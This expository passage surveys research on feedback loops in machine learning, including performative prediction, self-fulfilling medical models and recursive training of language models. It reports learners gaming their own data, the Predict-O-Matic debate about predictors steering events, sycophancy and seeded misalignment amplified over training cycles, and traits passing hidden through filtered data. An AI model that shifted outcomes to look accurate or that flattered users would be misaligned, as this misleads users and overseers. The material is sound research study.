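In other settings, past decisions leave no such variation. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) warns that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail for selective labels, even when the records contain everything that influenced the decisions. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, there are no results from such patients to give extra weight. The paper proposes filling some of these gaps by using the experts'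 judgement in place of an observed outcome in cases where experts consistently make the same decision. A mistake that the experts share would then enter the training data as a label.

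## What if predictions change what they predict?

Police patrols can deter crime as well as record it, so a model that directs them may change the crime rate. The argument that accuracy prevents feedback loops assumes that outcomes don't depend on the model. When they do, a model can match all past data exactly, with no bias and no variance, and still change future data as soon as someone uses it.

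Suppose a website publishes a forecast of how many people will come to a weekly chess evening. Ten people come on average if it publishes nothing. Players like company, so every two people in the forecast attract one extra player:

average attendance = 10 + 0.5 × forecast.

The site trains its first model on years of records from before it published any forecasts. The model correctly predicts 10, the site publishes that number, and 15 people come. The site retrains the model on the new data, the model predicts 15, and 17.5 people come on average. The next forecasts are 17.5, 18.75 and 19.375, approaching 20. A forecast of 20 is exactly right, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Further retraining changes nothing, and tests on current data would show no fault, although only 10 people would come without the forecasts.

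Let e be the gap between the forecast and those ten people. Then next e = 0.5 × current e + 5. The gain is 0.5. The players' response adds 5 every round, as a bias in training would, even though the training makes no error. In Malik and Manzoor's model of house prices, an exact valuation left prices unchanged, but here the forecast adds to attendance, so even a correct forecast changes it.

People can also respond in the opposite direction. If chess players preferred quiet evenings, they would stay away when the forecast was high. Fybish and Susnjak call a feedback loop self-fulfilling if predictions lead to decisions that confirm them, and self-negating if people's reactions prevent the predicted outcome. For example, a hospital may predict that a patient will soon be readmitted, arrange extra follow-up care and so prevent the readmission.

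| Average attendance | Successive forecasts, starting at 10 | Accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5 × forecast | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 … | 20, which retraining approaches |
| 10 − 0.5 × forecast | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 … | About 6.7, which retraining approaches |
| 10 − forecast | 10, 0, 10, 0 … | 5, which retraining never reaches |
| 10 + forecast | 10, 20, 30, 40 … | None |

### Stable models and optimal models

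Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such cases. They write θ for a model's parameters, which in the chess example is just the number it forecasts. D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people use model θ. In ordinary machine learning, this distribution is the same for every model. Here it can differ from model to model, so a fair test of a model must use the data that result from its own use. The expected loss in that test is the performative risk:

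PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where z is a single case, with its inputs and outcome, and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on that case, such as its squared error.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from its use. A developer could check this by deploying the model, collecting data and seeing whether retraining changes anything. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. To check for optimality, the developer would have to deploy every possible model and compare how well each one predicts the data that result from its own use. Retraining compares models on data that already exist, so it can settle only on stable models, which are its fixed points.

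In the chess example, 20 is both stable and optimal if the forecast doesn't affect how much attendance varies. The stable and optimal predictions can differ when a prediction also makes the outcome more or less certain. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. In a version with numbers added, a model gives heads a probability of 0.5 + θ for half of the tosses, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. For the other half, heads and tails are swapped.

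The stable model, with θ = 0.25, predicts a 75 per cent chance of heads for the first kind of toss, and heads come up 75 per cent of the time. The optimal model, with θ = 0.33, predicts an 83 per cent chance, which is too high because heads come up only 77 per cent of the time. Its expected squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable.

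### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining with unlimited data converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε, measured by how far probability has to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The slope of the loss changes by at most β when the parameters or the data change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its lowest point.

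One round of use and retraining leaves two models at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were, so this ratio is an upper limit on the gain. With squared error in the chess example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5, as before. The theorem guarantees a forecast within 0.1 of 20 after ten rounds, and the actual sequence gets that close in seven.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A navigation app can have this problem. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the fastest route becomes congested when many drivers follow the app's advice. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1, and every prediction is wrong. The performative optimum is to predict 0.5, which is always off by 0.5.

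With limited data, sampling error prevents exact convergence. Perdomo and colleagues show that a model can still get close to the stable point and stay close to it if ε is below γ/(2β) and each round has enough data. The amount of data their proof requires grows very quickly with the number of variables.

They also show that stable and optimal models are close together if outcomes respond only weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart when the response is strong, and identify conditions under which a developer can minimise the performative risk directly. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), finding an optimal model requires much stricter assumptions than finding a stable one, and most research has concentrated on stability.

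Neither concept compares using the model with using no model. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) note in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that the theory leaves out this case, so it can't measure the effect of introducing a model. In the chess example, 20 would count as stable, but the theory wouldn't show that the forecasts had doubled attendance.

They also consider a predictor whose target is the outcome that would occur without any model. Under their assumptions, retraining this predictor for the same target doesn't change it. If the chess site knew how players respond, it could estimate attendance without a forecast by subtracting half of each forecast from the attendance that followed. A forecast of 10 would bring 15 people, the site would subtract 5, and the next model would again predict 10. Ten people would come on an evening without a forecast,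 so the forecast would be wrong every evening the site published it.

### More than one accurate prediction

Some systems have several fixed points, so different predictions about the same people can each be exactly right once acted on. Suppose a bank charges a higher interest rate to any type of borrower whose predicted default rate is above 15 per cent. In one type, 10 per cent of borrowers default at the standard rate and 20 per cent at the higher rate. If the model predicts 10 per cent, the bank charges the standard rate and 10 per cent default. If it predicts 20 per cent, the bank charges the higher rate and 20 per cent default.

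The starting model determines which prediction the feedback loop settles on. Suppose the bank has lent only at the standard interest rate, and a small sample gives a default rate of 16 per cent when the true rate is 10. The bank raises the interest rate, 20 per cent of borrowers default, and the next model predicts 20 per cent. More data only make that estimate more precise. The random error in the first sample has a permanent effect, even though the model's prediction is now correct.

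In this example the gain near each fixed point is zero, because a prediction of 11 per cent leads straight back to 10. A developer who tested the system with small errors would find it stable. Only an error large enough to cross the 15 per cent threshold moves the system to the other fixed point. Under its conditions, Perdomo and colleagues' theorem allows only one stable model, so several fixed points require a strong response somewhere, such as the jump in the interest rate.

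Comparing squared errors would favour the lower default rate here, but only because outcomes are easier to predict at that rate. The noise is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 at the standard interest rate and 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 at the higher one. For a riskier type of borrower, 40 per cent of whom default at the standard rate and 90 per cent at the higher rate, the noise is 0.24 at the standard rate and 0.09 at the higher one. A bank that chose its model by performative risk would choose the one that leads 90 per cent of these borrowers to default, because that outcome is easier to predict.

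Someone therefore has to choose between accurate predictions on grounds other than accuracy. Fybish and Susnjak describe two views that Khosrowi distinguishes. On the appraisal view, a prediction's effects can be a reason to favour it. On the mitigation view, modellers should anticipate people's responses and correct for them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first can undermine a model's credibility and the second may give up benefits. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* observes that most critics of self-fulfilling predictions object to their bad consequences. The bank's prediction of 20 per cent is open to that objection even though it is accurate.

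### Medical models that stay accurate while harming patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and it then treats only patients with a good predicted outcome. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who would benefit most.

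Suppose the hospital previously treated 100 patients of each kind. With treatment, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing ones survive for six months, and the model learns these rates exactly. Without treatment, only 30 of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive, so the new policy leads to 20 more deaths in that time. Yet the AUC, the measure of ranking used in the intensive-care study, rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the model already ranked patients with fast-growing tumours lower and withholding their treatment widened the gap in survival between the groups.

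"Accurate" in the paper's title refers to this kind of ranking. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and work out what a change in the AUC implies about the model's effect on patients.

| Patients the hospital treats under the model | Patients it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
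|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those with a bad predicted outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those with a bad predicted outcome | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row covers a successful heart-disease model. Doctors start giving high-risk patients a drug that prevents heart attacks, so these patients' risk moves closer to that of the others. The model then ranks patients less well, which lowers its AUC. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it even though it was helping to prevent heart attacks. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose under ordinary conditions, including cases where the treatment helped patients on average and the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

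Checking calibration would reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example, at least at first. The model predicts that 50 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 30 per cent do. The paper proves that, in its setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then either each group receives the same treatment as before, or the treatment makes no difference for the groups whose care has changed.

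Retraining can hide this warning. If the hospital retrains on the new records, the next model predicts 30 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours. The hospital continues to withhold treatment and 30 per cent of these patients again survive, so the model is perfectly calibrated. It also appears harmless in a comparison with the previous year, because the harm had already occurred by then. This is a fixed point, where accurate predictions keep a bad policy in place.

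Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomized trial to test whether a model helps. The trial would give the model to some clinicians, chosen at random, and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. Monitoring prediction quality alone can't show whether the model helps.

A developer may also test a model on people who respond to it differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) studies predictions that affect a sample (such as an app's existing users), the wider population (such as all its potential users), or both. In the worst case, the predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample but self-negating in the population. For example, existing users of a fitness app might exercise more to match its forecasts, while new users find the forecasts discouraging and exercise less. The forecasts would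 then look accurate in the developer's data on existing users, even though they were failing for new users.

Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how much a model's performance can differ between the sample and the population, and illustrate them with data on assigning people to job training. They find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. Retraining on data that predictions have distorted can still improve these guarantees.

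### When does training reward a model for shifting its data?

The biased coin showed that a model can reduce its error by making outcomes easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't reward this directly, because it treats the latest data as fixed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines training methods that do. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. This can be desirable, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and prevents the crash it predicted. A news recommender that drives away readers with unpredictable tastes would improve its accuracy, but not in the way its developer intended.

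Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the measured performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. They designed two very simple "unit tests" to find out which training methods reveal an incentive to shift the data.

In the first test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the error in the next round. If that variance is greater than 0.25, the inaccurate prediction gives a lower total error over time.

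Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts parameters to reduce the current error, almost never learned to do this. It calculates how a different prediction would have changed the error on numbers that have already appeared. For the second number, this pulls the prediction towards 0. The benefit appears one round later, in the error for the first number, and the calculation leaves out the earlier prediction's effect on that error.

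Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often ended up predicting more than 0.5. Some learners predict above 0.5 for a while by chance, and their later errors fall. The method then copies them because it selects for low error, whatever the cause.

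### A test with a past self

The second test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays each round against its own previous choice. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but takes one point from the next. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 points per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learning algorithm to optimize only the current reward, so it should always defect. It did so without population-based training, but many learners cooperated when population-based training was used.

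This happened even when the method compared learners after every round, using only their latest rewards. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because a learner's choices are correlated from one round to the next. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier choice. The comparison then favours cooperators, even though cooperating lowers the current reward.

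Methods other than selection among a population can also reveal the incentive. In one experiment, a single learner that ignored future rewards used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This depended on a particular starting state and an artificial first memory, and without something like them, the learner always defected. Another experiment replaced population-based training with a second learning process that added up rewards over one or more rounds. This also produced cooperation, but only when the process covered more than one round.

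These results show that accuracy does not always prevent feedback. In the first test, a learner that always predicts 0 for both numbers never changes the data, and ordinary gradient descent keeps it predicting 0. Selection among learners can replace it with a less accurate one that benefits from an easier task. This requires the learners to differ, because copying the best of several identical learners changes nothing. Such differences are not the same as statistical variance, because learners can have different random starting parameters or settings even with unlimited data.

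### Recommending news to simulated readers

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. In each round, a reader arrives, the recommender chooses which article to put at the top, and the reader clicks on an article. Readers of that type become more or less likely to return, depending on their interest in the top article. Their interest in its topic also grows, because the researchers assumed that exposure makes people more receptive.

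The researchers compared 20 learners trained separately with 20 under population-based training, which selected those that predicted clicks most accurately. With selection, accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests changed more and the mix of readers changed sooner. After a few hundred rounds, typically only one type of reader was left. The simulation was built to allow such changes even without selection, so the experiment tested whether selection would make them faster or larger.

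A more accurate recommender might cause more change in its audience just because readers like its choices. To allow for this, Krueger and colleagues compared learners with the same accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training, but at low accuracy it caused less. The main results held only if the mix of readers started out roughly even and changed faster than individual interests. The simulation involved no real readers, so it can't show how strong the effect is on an actual news site.

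### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. The developer runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every round. A learner that makes one copy easier to predict then leaves it, and the next learner benefits. If there are more copies than rounds between comparisons, no learner returns to a copy before the method compares the learners' results.

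Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both unit tests almost to the level seen without population-based training. However, when there were only ten learners and a comparison after every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

Context swapping didn't work in the news simulation. Population-based training changed readers about as much with swapping as without it, and swapping made learning harder for recommenders trained separately. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting, because the copies develop different audiences and a good recommender for one audience may be bad for another. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect each other. On a real news site, readers could share articles, so the developer might be unable to keep the audiences separate.

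### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Writers on AI alignment have debated whether a powerful system trained only to predict would steer people towards self-fulfilling predictions. The debate began with Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about such a machine. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that the system would not do this by default, and offered a prize for a clear explanation of what could go wrong.

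John_Maxwell compared the machine with a stock analyst who believes that a company's shares are overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that this prediction would make investors sell and so prove itself wrong, and looks for a different one that would remain true after publication. This search for a fixed point is an extra step that fitting past situations to past outcomes does not require. A learning algorithm that does only such fitting may treat information about itself like any other data, which is what the post means by "dualist".

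One commenter replied that training favours simple models. The commenter argued that a system that models the world well enough to include itself would contain its prediction process twice, once to make predictions and once as part of its model of the world. A simpler model would use one copy for both, and so would connect its predictions with their effects. John_Maxwell answered that training data usually contain nothing about the model, and that a model can use a process without recognising it as its own.

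Another commenter described a different kind of training, in which the machine publishes predictions, waits for the outcomes and learns from its success. Over a long enough time, this would select models that find self-fulfilling predictions, because those predictions come true. John_Maxwell accepted that this resembles reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its actions, but said that the post was about something else. Here the two sides mainly disagreed about which training method to consider. Krueger and colleagues' unit tests are consistent with this, since learners trained by gradient descent alone did not act on the incentive, while learners selected by their results did. Those learners were extremely simple, though, so the tests can't show whether a large model would develop a representation of itself.

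A machine can also reach a self-fulfilling prediction without searching for one, as the chess forecasts did. A third commenter gave an example in which predicting A makes A happen 99 per cent of the time and B otherwise, while predicting B always makes B happen. Suppose the machine picks each prediction at random, with probabilities equal to the outcome frequencies in the latest data. The share of A predictions then falls by 1 per cent of its current value each round and halves in about 69 rounds. Eventually the machine always predicts B and is always right, although nothing in its training rewarded it for influencing events.

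John_Maxwell's follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes other ways this could happen. People might repeat a question, with the machine accounting each time for how they reacted to its last answer, until the answer stops changing. Two machines that are given information about each other's predictions could reach a stable answer in the same way, without either modelling itself. A machine might also make a forecast by revising a story about the future until it seems plausible. If the story includes a predictor with a reputation for always being right, versions in which that predictor is wrong will seem implausible, so the revisions may stop at a story in which its prediction comes true. In a later comment, John_Maxwell acknowledged that this wouldn't always happen.

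The follow-up suggests asking the machine what would happen if everyone ignored its prediction, and then what would happen if people took a particular action. For the chess evening, the first answer would be 10. But attendance after a published forecast can't confirm that answer unless the site already knows how players respond to forecasts. To check it, the site could withhold its forecast on some randomly chosen evenings and count how many players come.

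## Do language models amplify their own traits?

When a language model flatters its users, a later model may learn from the flattering text. If the later model flatters more than the earlier one did, the trait has been amplified. A model's text can reach a later model's training by four routes.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a language model on a huge collection of text, much of it copied from the web. Web pages written by one model can therefore help train the next. In the later stages, called post-training, developers use model-written text on purpose. They may fine-tune a model on synthetic data, such as an earlier model's answers to sample questions. They may also collect preference data, in which a user, a paid annotator or another model picks the better of two model-written answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives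 a score for each, and learns to write more of what scored well.

A model that picks the better answer can add its own bias. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on translation, text generation and mathematics, and found that all six favoured their own output. When the models revised their answers using their own feedback, the text became more fluent but the favouritism grew. Larger model size and accurate outside feedback reduced it. The study didn't retrain the models, so it found a bias that could enter preference data but didn't test a full feedback loop.

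### How much of the web do models write?

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran a detector on the longest paragraph of each page. By the end of the period, the detector classified about 35 per cent of new websites as written or edited by AI, up from none before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

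Developers collect old pages as well as new ones. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the share of all pages in Common Crawl, an open web archive that developers use for pretraining, that contain text AI has written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots and corrected for detector errors, using snapshots from before 2022 to see how often the detectors flag human text. In August 2026, the share was about 24 per cent overall, 33 per cent for pages only in English and 17 per cent for pages with no English. The overall share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

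The increase is uneven. The share was about 12 per cent on the few hundred domains that other important sites link to most, and 27.5 per cent on the least connected domains. It was near 6 per cent on government and university sites. A developer who favours well-connected or official sources would therefore collect less model-written text than the average suggests.

If one model had written 24 per cent of its successor's training text, the gain through this route would be about 0.24. A bias introduced again in every round would settle at 1/(1 − 0.24), or about 1.3 times its original size. The gain is probably lower for a single company's model, because text on the web comes from many models and people rewrite some of it. It would be higher for a bias that all these models share. Dolezal and colleagues expect web text to affect pretraining more than post-training, which mostly uses newly generated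 data.

### Seven seeded traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait and then trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The seven traits were:

- "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone
- misalignment, shown for example as reckless financial advice
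- hopelessness
- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise
- pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia
- misanthropy.

Each experiment began by training a model on a small set of examples that showed the trait. That model then produced the training data for the next model, and so on for several cycles. The experiments used three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce chat answers. Synthetic document fine-tuning does the same with free-form documents, to imitate pretraining on a small scale. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

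Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each model's answers to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if any model from the fourth cycle onwards scored at least 15 points above the seeded model. They chose 15 points to exceed the noise in the scoring.

Traits mostly faded or stayed constant with the two imitation methods. Document fine-tuning amplified a trait in only 12 of 270 runs: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In supervised fine-tuning, the lucky trait amplified when the seeded model had learned from 24 examples and each cycle used 30 or 40 new answers. With 26 examples, the score fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets made traits last longer without strengthening them, and in one experiment bliss persisted for 20 cycles.

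The researchers also repeated some of the supervised runs that had shown amplification, changing only the random numbers. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 repeats when they reused the same seeded model, but in only one of 170 when they retrained the seeded model too. Of the 43, 36 involved hopelessness. The seeded models' scores were very sensitive to the number of examples. For hopelessness, 14 examples were enough to pass a score of 5, 16 to pass 40, and 18 to pass 80.

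Much of this could be chance drift from small samples, as in the repeated coin tosses. Selecting runs that rose by 15 points will pick out those that happened to drift upwards. Chance may not explain every case, though, since some of the document runs amplified again under different training settings.

### Does a stronger trait ruin the text?

In most of the runs where imitation amplified a trait, the text also became less coherent. One "lucky" model eventually wrote little except luck-related emojis, and a model trained for hopelessness repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues regard this incoherence as a natural defence, because a developer would notice such a model and users would have little reason to spread its text.

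The defence is weaker for some traits. Models with amplified sycophancy still wrote fluently while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measures the gap between how well a model recognises men's and women's professions from short biographies. Over repeated training on human-written text, the gap stayed roughly between 11 and 13. With synthetic text it reached 14 to 20, depending on the method, and it generally began to grow before scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped significantly. A developer who watched only general performance could miss that change.

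### What restarting does to the gain

In Roe and colleagues' experiments, only preference training amplified traits reliably, and only when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights.

| Training method | Each cycle restarts from the initial model | Each cycle continues from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Rare, and sensitive to small changes | Similar to restarting, in tests with hopelessness |
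| Document fine-tuning | 12 of 270 runs | No significant cases, in tests with one small model |
| Preference training (DPO) | Almost never | Reliable for lucky and bliss, moderate for misanthropy, very slight for misalignment |

A simple mathematical model can explain the difference. Let e be the amount by which a trait exceeds its level in the initial model, and let the gain be the fraction of e that carries over from one cycle to the next. A restarted model begins with e = 0 and can learn the trait only from its predecessor's text. If it picks up nine-tenths of the excess, the gain is 0.9, and a starting excess of 50 points falls to about 17 after ten cycles. If it copies the text perfectly, the gain is 1 and the excess stays the same. A model that instead continues training on samples of its own text already matches them on average, so the gain is again about 1.

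Preference training can push a model beyond its data. In the main experiment, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Training therefore favoured whatever distinguished the two. Suppose one cycle adds half of the current difference. If training continues from the latest model,

next e = e + 0.5e = 1.5e,

and an excess of 4 points grows to about 30 in five cycles. If training restarts from the initial model, the same push starts from zero:

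next e = 0 + 0.5e = 0.5e.

The excess now halves every cycle. Restarting reduces the gain by 1 because the new model inherits the trait only through its data, not also through its weights.

A restarted loop could still amplify a trait if a single cycle's push exceeded the whole difference. Roe and colleagues found a rise in only one such configuration, which combined a large dataset with a learning rate that never fell, and the score stopped rising after the second cycle. DPO also penalizes moving away from the model at the start of the cycle. With restarts, that is always the initial model, so the penalty keeps each new model near it. Without restarts, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each cycle but not how far it moves in total.

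The experiment assumes that users always prefer the newest model's answers, but real users might stop preferring a trait once it became extreme. The researchers still consider sycophancy a plausible case of amplification, because people may keep rewarding agreement. They recommend limiting how many preference cycles build on one another. They tested Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, on datasets far smaller than a major developer would use.

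### Political bias in GPT-2 and Llama

Other experiments have found amplification without preference training. Roe and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-2 became more politically biased as it trained repeatedly on political documents it had written. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe an accompanying simulation in *How Machine Learning Models Amplify Bias During Training* and name two conditions for amplification: the pretrained model must already be biased, and learning must weight some examples more than others. They refitted a known, symmetric distribution over ten generations, and it stayed nearly the same without the biased starting model and the weighting.

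To see how the two conditions can work together, suppose half of the articles in a dataset lean right, but a model's pretraining makes each right-leaning article count as much as 1.5 left-leaning ones. The model learns to lean right 60 per cent of the time. If it writes the next dataset and the same weighting applies, the share rises to 69 per cent, then to 77 per cent after another round. Restarting from the pretrained model each round wouldn't prevent this, because the tilt comes from pretraining and would bias every round.

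In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of loop with a change in who uses the model, like the loss of non-native speakers in the speech-recognition example. They had no data on real users, so they simulated the change by reducing one group's share of the prompts in equal steps.

In their main task, models continued news articles, and a classifier judged whether each continuation leaned left or right. The first dataset had 3,000 left-leaning articles and 2,000 right-leaning ones. The left-leaning share then fell each generation. On a balanced set of test articles, a neutral model would lean right about 50 per cent of the time. The results for Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, were:

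| Right-leaning continuations | First model | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training, model-written text | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Continued training, human-written text | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Restarted training, model-written text | 55.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Restarted training, human-written text | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

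The rows with human text show how much of the rise came from the imposed change in the mix of articles. By the third generation, model-written text had added about 12 points to that part of the rise when training continued, but only 4 when it restarted. Restarting slowed the growth here too, although the bias still rose. However, Wang, Cai and colleagues point out that a restarted model may lose what earlier generations learned, especially if the original data are no longer available.

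Keeping all the earlier data slowed the rise in bias but did not reverse it. On the news task, it worked better to choose among four candidate continuations with a scoring rule and to sample more from the shrinking group. On a mathematics task, the gap between easy and hard problems narrowed, but this was not an improvement in fairness, because the models were getting worse at solving problems overall.

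### Do these results conflict?

The three sets of experiments differ mostly in the traits they test. Roe and colleagues implanted traits that the initial model lacked or showed only weakly, so each restart pulled the model back towards its original behaviour. The political experiments followed a leaning that the model may already have had. After its first round of training, Llama leaned slightly to the right, even though 60 per cent of its training articles leaned left. Roe and colleagues also cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who prove that in a theoretical model, repeated learning is certain to amplify biases in a model's initial expectations. If this explains the different results, repeated imitation tends to strengthen traits that pretraining made likely and to lose traits that a few examples added. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by comparing both kinds of trait under the same training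 procedure.

Whether a rise counts as amplification also depends on the definition. Llama's score rose by 15.5 points with continued training and 9 points with restarts. Even if the scales were comparable, a 15-point threshold would count only the first as amplification. The political experiment also stopped at the third generation, while Roe and colleagues counted only rises from the fourth cycle onwards.

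### Models that learn from each other

Web text comes from many models, so a new model learns partly from other models' outputs. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?*, studied this with theory and experiments. They found that it can help models by exposing them to concepts missing from their own training data, but can also make them perform more alike on shared tasks.

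Suppose model A uses "start" 70 per cent of the time and model B 50 per cent, while people use it 55 per cent of the time. If each model's successor trains equally on text from A and B, both successors learn 60 per cent. The difference between the models disappears in one round, so the gain for that difference is zero. Their average stays 5 points too high, so the gain for the shared error is one. Learning from competitors therefore corrects mistakes that differ between models, but only human text or other outside evidence can correct the mistakes they share.

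People can also influence such a loop by choosing which outputs to keep. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* notes that earlier research found this could steer a single model towards what people prefer. It examines several models that train on one another's outputs, so the choices made for one model also affect the others' data.

### Traits in unrelated data

A language model can pick up an unwanted trait from training data even after developers delete every text that mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers came to favour owls too, even though the researchers had filtered the data for references to the trait. The effect also appeared with computer code and step-by-step reasoning.

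The researchers observed the transfer when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the base models differed. Their theory suggests this is because, when two networks start with the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Another base model uses its weights differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't make it prefer owls.

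The shared-base condition makes this mainly a risk within one family of models, such as when a company fine-tunes a new version on answers from another model in that family. Restarting from the initial weights doesn't remove the risk, because the restarted model still shares a base with the model that generated the data. But transfer doesn't imply amplification, because the student may acquire the trait more weakly than the teacher had it, as happened with many of the traits in Roe and colleagues' experiments.

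### The lock-in hypothesis

People can also carry a trait from one model to the next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn beliefs from human text and repeat them to users, who become more confident in those beliefs and write text that trains later models. Opinions would become less varied, and false beliefs could become hard to dislodge.

Qiu and colleagues reproduced this loop in simulations with language models. They also analysed real conversations with GPT models and found that the variety of what users wrote dropped suddenly and stayed lower after new versions appeared. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or encourage different uses, so the timing doesn't prove that users' beliefs changed.

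Evidence from the web is mixed. Dolezal and colleagues found that sites with AI text were 33 per cent more similar in meaning to one another than other sites were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. Pages were also more alike in meaning in months with more AI text. But they found no statistically significant link between AI text and factual errors or uniformity of style. They measured published text, so their results can't show whether readers changed their minds.

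A belief could also become locked in without amplification if each model merely copied it, since errors persist at a gain of 1. The bliss trait that lasted 20 cycles without growing is a small example. But in that experiment, models supplied all the data after the first cycle, while the real web still receives new text from people who disagree with one another.

### Why reinforcement learning needs varied answers

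When a model learns by reinforcement, its answers determine what it can learn, much as a bank sees repayments only on the loans it approves. In a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem and a program scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem.

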